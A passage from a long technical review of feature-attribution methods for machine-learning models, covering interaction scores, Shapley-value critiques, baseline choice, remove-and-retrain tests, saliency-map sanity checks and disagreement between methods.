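Measuring interactions can correct misleading scores for single words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies the double negative. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and it answered wrongly 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues took as a sign that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in a final sentence about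 not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 percent. This supports the scores, but they are for single words, not interactions.

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number about tenfold by also using the fact that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In their samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80 percent of the groups formed by dropping one member from a top-ranked group were also top-ranked. They measured this on surrogates that SPEX had already fitted well, so the figure may not hold for models that SPEX can't fit.

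ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Boosting adds small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree's Fourier coefficients can be calculated from its splits without running the language model again, and about 200 coefficients gave almost the same accuracy as the full set. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks for n features, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than the Lasso, which scores each feature separately. Computing time fell about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model, a smaller reduction than in the number of model runs.

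The trees do poorly when an interaction has no smaller parts. Suppose removing any one of three words always flips the output. Each word then has no effect when averaged over whether the other two are present, so splitting on any single word doesn't improve the tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations.

### Whether a fair division answers the question

Shapley values handle some cases in which simpler methods fail. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, occlusion gave neither feature any credit, and RISE gave some to a third feature that the model ignores. The Shapley values are 0.5 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and 0 for the third feature. Lundberg and Lee also argue for Shapley values on the grounds of consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if a change to the model raises that feature's marginal contributions or leaves them the same. They proved that an additive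 method that gives no credit to missing features must violate consistency or completeness unless it produces Shapley values.

They also asked people to divide credit in simple stories. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned $1 for each correct answer by its top scorer, or $5 in total. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed with Shapley values much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But Shapley's axioms were written for dividing winnings, so this agreement is weak evidence that they suit someone who wants to understand or change a decision.

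In another of the stories, a sickness score is 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, although curing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5.

Kumar and colleagues argue that this mismatch is general. They single out the linearity axiom, which game theorists have called "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, a rule could ignore features that never matter and divide the total equally among the rest. In the two-feature example, each would get 0.35, whereas linearity leads to scores of 0.45 and 0.25. Linearity has an obvious meaning for a random forest, whose output is an average of its trees, but it is harder to see why it should apply to a model that multiplies its features. If a model multiplies d independent features that average 0, Shapley values give each feature 1/d of the output,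 so at (10, 0.1, 1) each gets a third.

Kumar and colleagues' second objection is that Shapley values don't fit the questions people ask. Drawing on research into everyday explanation, they say that people want to know why one outcome occurred instead of another, and that they select a few relevant contrasts. A Shapley value compares the prediction with an average output that may match no real case, and averages over every possible contrast. They discuss a beetle that, at a certain temperature, grows long wings if it has either of two mutations. If it has both, only the temperature was necessary, so people prefer it as the explanation. The Shapley value also ranks temperature first, with 2/3 of the credit, but it gives 1/6 to each mutation even though removing either one would change nothing.

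A positive Shapley value also doesn't show whether increasing a feature would increase the output. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2, and because the average output is 0, x has a Shapley value of 2. Yet raising x to 2 would lower the output to 1. Later papers proved broader limits. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can receive higher scores than relevant ones, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that inferring a model's behaviour from SHAP scores can be no better than guessing.

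## What does it mean to remove a feature?

The Shapley formula starts from v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. But a network built for 10,000 pixel values can't run on 9,000, so the missing 1,000 need replacement values. Occlusion, LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also require replacement values. All these methods compare the input with some alternative, and their scores mean little until the reader knows what that alternative was. The plain gradient is an exception, because it compares the input only with very slightly altered copies of itself.

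*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to turn the measurements into scores. In this scheme, occlusion and RISE both set pixels to zero and measure the prediction, and differ only in how they turn the measurements into scores. Covert and colleagues recombined such choices to produce more than 60 new methods.

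### Stand-ins for a missing feature

| Stand-in | What the input is compared with | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | A blank input | Black may itself be evidence |
| Blur | The same scene without fine detail | Broad shapes and colours remain |
| Dataset mean | An average input | The average may resemble no real case |
| Random training examples | Typical inputs | Mixing two examples can give an impossible one |
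| Generated in-fill | A realistic alternative | The result depends on the generator |
| Mask token (text) | A text with a marked gap | Many models never learned what the token means |
| Deletion (text) | A shorter text | Later words move and the grammar may break |

The choice of baseline can matter a lot in integrated gradients. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, however the model uses it, because its value is the same in the input and the baseline. Gradient times input also gives black pixels a score of zero.

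Suppose a classifier detects a dark spot beside a bright one by computing F = x₁ − x₂, where 0 is black and 1 is white. For the input (1, 0), the output is 1.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of white pixel | Score of black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three sets of scores satisfy completeness, so completeness doesn't determine which baseline to use. A method called expected gradients avoids depending on a single colour by averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. A pixel then scores zero automatically only if it matches every baseline in the sample.

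Even a baseline that looks right can fail. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that they knew which pixels mattered. The network counted pixels of certain colours and ignored a nearly black background with the value (20, 20, 20). They scored each method by its F₁, which is high only if a map covers most of the relevant pixels and little else, and counted 0.5 or more as a pass. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the background colour and failed when it was pure black. Occlusion was similarly sensitive to the baseline. With real photographs, researchers can't look up which colour the model treats as empty.

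### Two kinds of Shapley value

A method can also average the model's output over many values of the absent features. Under the marginal, or interventional, convention, it draws those values from the whole dataset, regardless of the present features. Under the conditional convention, it draws them only from cases that match the present features.

Let f(x) = x₁, and let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁ with a mean of 0. For the input (1, 1), the average outputs are:

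| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The conventions give different values when only x₂ is present. Since x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, the conditional average is 1. The marginal average does not account for this link, so it stays at 0.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They treat the program's inputs as causes of its output. To measure an input's effect, an experimenter sets it to a value without intervening on the other inputs, which are drawn from their usual distribution. This requires no assumptions about what causes what in the outside world, only that the inputs determine the output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal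 ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition wrong, because the definition gives x₂ credit even though f never uses it. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies to v rather than f, and the conditional v changes when x₂ is added.

The argument for the conditional version is that marginal averaging runs the model on inputs that could not occur. If x₂ always equals x₁, for example, no real case looks like (1, −1). Researchers call such inputs off-manifold because they lie away from the region the real data occupies. Frye and others, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), show that splicing pixels from other digits into a handwritten digit gives highly unrealistic images. To stay near the data, they propose either training a generative model to fill in the absent features or training a model to predict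 v(S) directly.

Unrealistic inputs can dominate the scores. The model g(x) = 101x₁ − 100x₂ gives the same output as f on every real case, because the two features are always equal. Its marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are 101 and −100, while its conditional values are still 0.5 and 0.5. The marginal scores correctly describe the formula, including its behaviour on inputs that never occur. The conditional scores describe how informative the features are about the output, so they are the same for f and g.

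Covert and colleagues favour the conditional version on different grounds. They argue that it is the only form of removal consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that it lets removal-based scores measure the information a feature carries. It is harder to use in practice because it requires modelling how the features depend on each other. Kumar and colleagues find serious problems with both versions, citing this extra modelling for conditional values and off-manifold inputs for marginal ones. They also note that some researchers welcome credit for features the model uses only indirectly. An auditor might want to know whether a lender's model tracks ethnicity through postcodes, even if ethnicity isn't an input. But a lender that must report the factors it "actually considered or scored" needs the marginal version, because the conditional one could credit a factor the lender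 never scored.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third approach, in which setting one feature also changes the features it causes. In the copy example, x₂ gets half the credit if it causes x₁ and none if x₁ causes it. The method requires knowing the direction of causation, which the data alone may not reveal.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't resolve the dispute. The theorem gives only one way to divide the credit for a given value function v, but researchers can build v by retraining the model on each subset, by conditioning, or by sampling each feature separately. The scores also depend on the reference data, even when the features are independent. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ and each feature is either 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90 percent of cases and x₂ is 2 in half of them, the scores at (2,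 2) are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi say this kind of result violates symmetry, because the model treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues think it is reasonable, because the value farther from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Off-manifold inputs also undermine tests of attributions, including the deletion and insertion tests that Petsiuk and colleagues used to compare RISE with other methods. Suppose a deletion test removes an image's four patches in the order given by one map, and the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under that curve is 0.275. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 from the same starting point, the area is 0.725. The first map scores better because its area is smaller.

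The fall from 0.9 to 0.3 has two possible explanations that would produce the same curve. The patch may have contained the evidence the model used, or the model may have reacted to a black square unlike anything in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues used their hand-built network to measure the damage. They made one version that ignored unfamiliar colours and another that responded to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. They then ranked attribution methods by each test and by how well they matched the known correct answer, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. Their third test, Sensitivity-N, removes random groups of features and compares the change in output with the sum of the group's attribution scores.

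| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the unpredictable network, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. It was not very good with the other network either, so unfamiliar inputs are only part of the problem. The network was artificial, and a trained one may react to missing pixels more or less strongly.

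### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two explanations by retraining the model on the altered images, so that blanked-out pixels would no longer be unfamiliar. Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
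2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A map is rated better if it leads to a larger fall in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five ResNet-50 networks for each setting. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

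The random control shows why retraining matters. On ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy on clean images was 76.68 percent. Removing 90 percent of the pixels at random reduced it to 0.5 percent, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from the inputs being unfamiliar to the classifier rather than from the loss of information.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all appeared to work without retraining, but once the model was retrained they did no better than random removal and usually worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random removal.

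A poor ROAR score doesn't prove that a map misdescribes the original model. In the copy example, a correct map for f(x) = x₁ gives all the credit to x₁. If the tester removes x₁ everywhere, the retrained model can read the same information from x₂ and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the map. They also acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, which is one reason they remove several different fractions. *GANMEX* (2020), which generates realistic baselines for attribution methods, concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds a dataset's key features more than how well it describes a particular model. This also weakens the paper's own ROAR results, in which generated baselines beat zero baselines and expected gradients.

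Removing features can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a saliency map highlights exactly the pixels that make up a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped gap, and the retrained model may recognize the species from its outline.

A more damaging criticism concerns the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing scattered random pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses the model, so a good test should rate both as worthless. The retrained accuracies on a set of bird photographs, in percent, were:

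| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't recover a whole missing region. Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model (a result known as the data processing inequality). But it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some gains were small and the Grad-CAM results were inconclusive. ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such confounds, had the same bias, and blurring improved its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own method's maps raised their ROAR performance to about the level of Grad-CAM's.

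Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the best performers in the original comparison, seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Part of the two methods' lead may therefore come from the shape of the regions they removed.

### Training a model to handle gaps

Developers can train a model to handle missing features from the start instead of retraining it afterward. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution's scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered those changes. Replacing a word with zeros fails the second condition for an ordinary language model, because such a model never learned to treat zeros as a missing word.

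Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, from very few to nearly all, has been replaced by a mask token. Masked words are therefore a normal part of its input, and the fall in the output's logit when a word is masked should reflect the loss of that word and not the effect of unfamiliar input. For the scores they display, however, they use integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. The points along the path from the mask to the word are blends of the two. Madsen and colleagues describe these points as states the model was trained on, but training used only the mask or the word. By their own condition, masking a word outright is valid, but using the points along the path is more doubtful.

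There is little evidence so far that the input scores are accurate. All four of the paper's interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, and none measures whether the input scores predict the effect of masking words. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This suggests that the approach can perform reasonably well without unusually large amounts of compute, but it doesn't show that the scores are right.

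Training a model on inputs with masked features also brings removal closer to the conditional convention, because the model learns to infer the missing features from the remaining ones. If such a model receives x₁ and its copy x₂, its output can stay the same when only one of them is masked. Masking them one at a time then gives both a score of zero, as occlusion does for max(x₁, x₂).

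## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

Whereas deletion tests alter the input and keep the model, Adebayo and colleagues kept the image in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, and checked whether the saliency map changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs, so if its map matches the trained network's map, the map can't explain why the trained network predicted "dog".

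### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random numbers in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started at the output layer and worked down, randomizing one more layer at each step. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer and left all the others as trained. They used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9 percent, and randomized it in 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

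In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained the small networks on these labels until training accuracy passed 95 percent. The networks could only reach that accuracy by memorizing the pictures, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If the maps match, they can't reflect the link between a digit's shape and its label, because one of the networks never learned it.

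They compared maps using rank correlation, with and without the signs of their values. For ImageNet they added SSIM and the correlation between the two maps' histograms of edge directions. To check the measures, they compared real maps for 50 images with random noise. All four measures came within 0.005 of zero, so a high score indicates similarity.

The methods fell into three groups when the weights became random:

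| Method | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Still looked like the object, but signed rank correlation fell to about zero |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed when the higher layers became random |

One comparison used a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights.

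Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were random. The bug may also have affected the X-ray comparison, in which every layer was random. The main finding still held when Sixt and colleagues ran their own tests. The guided backpropagation map stayed the same when they randomized the last layer, which determines the prediction.

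### Why the outline survives

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no model or training data, but its output closely resembled some saliency maps. Someone who expects the network to rely on the bird in a photo will readily accept an outline of the bird as an explanation.

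Convolution can produce such outlines without any learning. Take a row of six pixels, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and slide a filter with the arbitrary weights −3 and 2 along it, covering two neighbouring pixels at a time. The five responses are 0, 0, 2, −1 and −1, so only the third unit is active after the ReLU. If the network's output is the sum of the units, its gradient is −3 for the third pixel, 2 for the fourth and 0 for the rest, which marks the edge between dark and bright. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network of this kind in two dimensions. Within a uniform region, every pixel has the same pattern of active units around it and gets the same gradient, while the pattern changes at an edge. They tentatively suggest that the same principle applies to deeper networks.

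Multiplying the gradient by the input preserves even more of the image. If the gradient is random, a pixel with brightness 0.9 still gets, on average, nine times the absolute score of a pixel with brightness 0.1. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors in place of gradients. So integrated gradients with a black baseline will show the shape of a handwritten digit whatever labels the network learned.

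### Backward rules that lose the later layers

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input. It probably produces outlines because it tends to reconstruct the image, a tendency that Nie, Zhang and Patel analyse in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018).

For example, suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0), and four filters have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two filters switch on, because only their weighted sums are positive. If both receive a backward signal of 1, the patch's scores are (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. If the later layers instead send signals of 1 and −1, the scores are (0, 2), which don't resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, and with many filters, the remaining positive signals tend to add up to a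 copy of the patch, whichever class they came from.

Sixt and colleagues found a different fault in rules that pass down only positive relevance, such as the positive-weights rule of layer-wise relevance propagation and the closely related rule in deep Taylor decomposition. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 75 percent of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 25 percent to the other. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the left neuron, and the one for "dog" with all of it on the right.

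| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) |
| 5 | (0.516, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.516) |
| 10 | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) |

Each layer halves the difference between the two classes, so almost none of it remains after ten layers. If the shares were 150 and −50 percent, which also sum to 100, each layer would double the difference.

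Sixt and colleagues prove the general version. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers can then change only the scale or sign of the map, and the scale disappears when the software adjusts the map for display.

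They tested this on 200 images per network by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They also replaced the relevance at the top of the network with pairs of random vectors and propagated these down through the network. Under nearly all the modified rules, the two vectors ended up pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

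DeepLIFT was the only modified method to pass, which Sixt and colleagues attributed to the interaction between positive and negative relevance. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the rest. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation also avoids this convergence, because in ReLU networks it amounts to gradient times input. A popular variant uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, its maps did change when the weights were randomized, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions, while the fine detail inside those regions stayed the same.

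Sixt and colleagues suggest that this could go unnoticed for years because standard test images contain one object each. If a photograph shows only a cat, nobody sees that the map for "dog" would be identical. They acknowledge that the loss may matter less where simple local features determine the prediction, as may be the case for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that the earlier theories describe behaviour already observed but can't predict anything new. It proposes that these maps represent the input information used in the decision rather than scores for the inputs. If so, a reader shouldn't use them to rank pixels by contribution.

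### Signs and shared zeros

In a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo and colleagues reported that trained and random networks give similar explanations, judged both by eye and by rank correlation. The first reply, a note by Sundararajan and Taly (2018), appeared before the full study and attributed the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis.

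One choice was to include pixels whose score is zero for any network. Nearly 80 percent of a typical handwritten-digit image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score zero both before and after randomization. Sundararajan and Taly show that two unrelated lists of 784 positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 after setting the same half of the entries to zero in both. When they repeated the test on 50 images without the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized.

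The similarity between the two maps settled at about 0.4 because both still contained the brightness of the same image. Multiplying the images by random vectors gave almost the same figure, 0.42.

The other choice was to drop the signs of the scores. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. When Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative scores in separate colours, parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative as the network became more random. The scores for the random networks also summed to nearly zero, as completeness requires when the output is close to the baseline output. Viewers can't see this because the software stretches every map to full brightness.

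Sundararajan and Taly studied only integrated gradients, on one dataset, and they say they have not shown that attributions are trustworthy. I think their objection holds for the attribution values, which do depend on the weights, but not for unsigned heatmaps, where a viewer will see an "8" whether the weights are trained or randomized.

### The effect of the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can also make a working method fail a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network's filters also respond to it. The two maps can then agree even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs, which usually centre one object, may have the same problem.

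They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what is in the picture:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both were 99 percent accurate.
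- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name the one from a chosen group of five classes. It was about 77 percent accurate.

Guided backpropagation passed the test each time. With the espresso and baboon pictures, its map for the fine-tuned network covered only the espresso, while its maps for a random network and for the network before fine-tuning covered both. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation based on this test. They compared the maps by eye and published no similarity scores.

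These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they don't contradict Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, which can differ in their early layers as well as their late ones. A network trained to ignore baboons may learn to do so partly in its early filters, so a method that loses information only from the last layers could still pass their test. Repeating the espresso test while randomizing only the final layer would be more informative.

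### When noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to a habit that grew up around the test, which is to rank methods by how much their maps change. They prove that noise does best on such a ranking. SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by this one:

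(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 score about 0.5, while two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of 0 and score 0.005. Lower scores are better in this test, and this term can only go lower if the covariance is negative. The same holds for rank correlation. Since gradients in deep networks resemble noise, part of their good result may come from the noise rather than from greater dependence on the weights.

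Second, they argue that a randomized network may keep much of its old behaviour. If the untouched early layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomization. When VGG-16's upper layers were randomized, a lake surface and a stretch of grass stayed irrelevant, while facial features and the outline of a fish stayed prominent.

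Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives two equal-sized groups of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random and the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula implies that the weak group's contribution matches the strong group's at most 3.2 percent of the time. In networks with skip connections, the signal can also bypass a randomized layer. After Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals. The saliency map barely changed, which was appropriate because the model had barely changed.

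Binder and colleagues also ranked the methods by occlusion, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, and measured how much the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This is close to the reverse of the randomization ranking.

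I would not take the occlusion ranking as the true one. Blurring alters a patch full of edges far more than a patch of clear sky, so a method that finds edges may rank well without describing the model. Binder and colleagues call occlusion an imperfect criterion. They accept the principle behind the randomization test but would use it only to check whether randomization affects the map, not to compare two methods that pass.

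Hedström and others have since proposed two repairs. Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomization test") averages each method's maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that a method gains less from being noisy. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and instead checks whether the map becomes more complex when the whole network is randomized once. Complexity is measured by the entropy of the map's scores, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over many values. The reasoning is that a map of a trained network should have structure that a map of a random network lacks. But a simple map can still be wrong, so a good score on this version doesn't prove faithfulness either.

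### What a pass or a failure establishes

The original test is still widely used, often as a formality. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both randomization tests to networks that find and label several objects in a picture, and researchers have adapted the idea of a randomized control to other interpretability methods. *SUNY* (2023), which introduces a new way of explaining image classifiers, shows maps for one example image under cascading randomization, notes that they change significantly, and concludes that its explanations pass. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists failing the sanity check as the typical fault of modified backward rules and gives guided backpropagation as the example.

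Passing the weight test is weak evidence that a saliency map shows which pixels mattered. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw the resulting noise as a map. The map would be identical on every run and would change completely if anyone altered a single weight, so it would pass every version of the test that relies on similarity between maps, even though it would contain no information about which pixels mattered.

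A failure can be much stronger evidence than a pass, but only if the randomization changed the network's output, the comparison kept the signs of the attributions where they were meaningful, and the image contained something the trained network should ignore. If the map stays the same under these conditions, the method can't explain what the randomized layers contribute. The positive-relevance rules fail this way on VGG-16, and a proof explains why. Their maps may still show what the early layers detect, but a developer can't use them to learn why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

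## Why do attributions differ between methods, retrained models and nearly identical inputs?

The main attribution methods can disagree even on a function of two features. One example is f(x) = x₁²x₂, with an input of (1, 1), where the output is 1, and a baseline of (0, 0), where the output is 0. LIME's scores depend on how it weights the altered copies, and the table uses the weights from the film review example (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1).

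| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question the scores answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | How fast does the output change if this feature changes slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | How much of the rise is due to this feature if both grow from 0 to 1 together? |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | How far does the output fall if only this feature goes to 0? |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much does this feature add, averaged over every order of arrival? |
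| LIME | 0.8 | 0.8 | How much does this feature add in the linear model that best fits the altered copies? |

All five rows are correct. Raising x₁ by 1 percent raises the output by about 2 percent, and the same increase in x₂ raises it by 1 percent, which matches the gradient. Setting either feature to 0 reduces the output to 0, which matches the occlusion result. At other inputs, two methods can rank the features in opposite orders. At (3, 1), for example, the gradient is (6, 9) and integrated gradients gives (6, 3).

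### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). All 25 used attribution methods in their work, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

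Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method scores a loan applicant's debt, income, age and years in the job at 5, −4, 2 and 1, while another scores them at 3, −6, −1 and 2. With the features ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, the measures give:

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three features that both methods list | 2/3 |
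| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both list with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | The order of all four features | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 2/3 |

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Their tabular data covered 4,937 criminal defendants with risk scores from the COMPAS program, and 1,000 German loan applicants. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. The gradient methods can't explain the last two, which are tree models. They also explained predictions from a recurrent network that sorted news sentences by topic, and from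 ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier.

On the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Sampling noise can't explain much of this, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores settled. With only seven features, they could run KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets and get exact Shapley values. Feature agreement looked better, but they measured it on the top five of the seven features, and two random sets of five would share 71 percent of their members on average.

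For the news classifier, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large segments, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored individual pixels.

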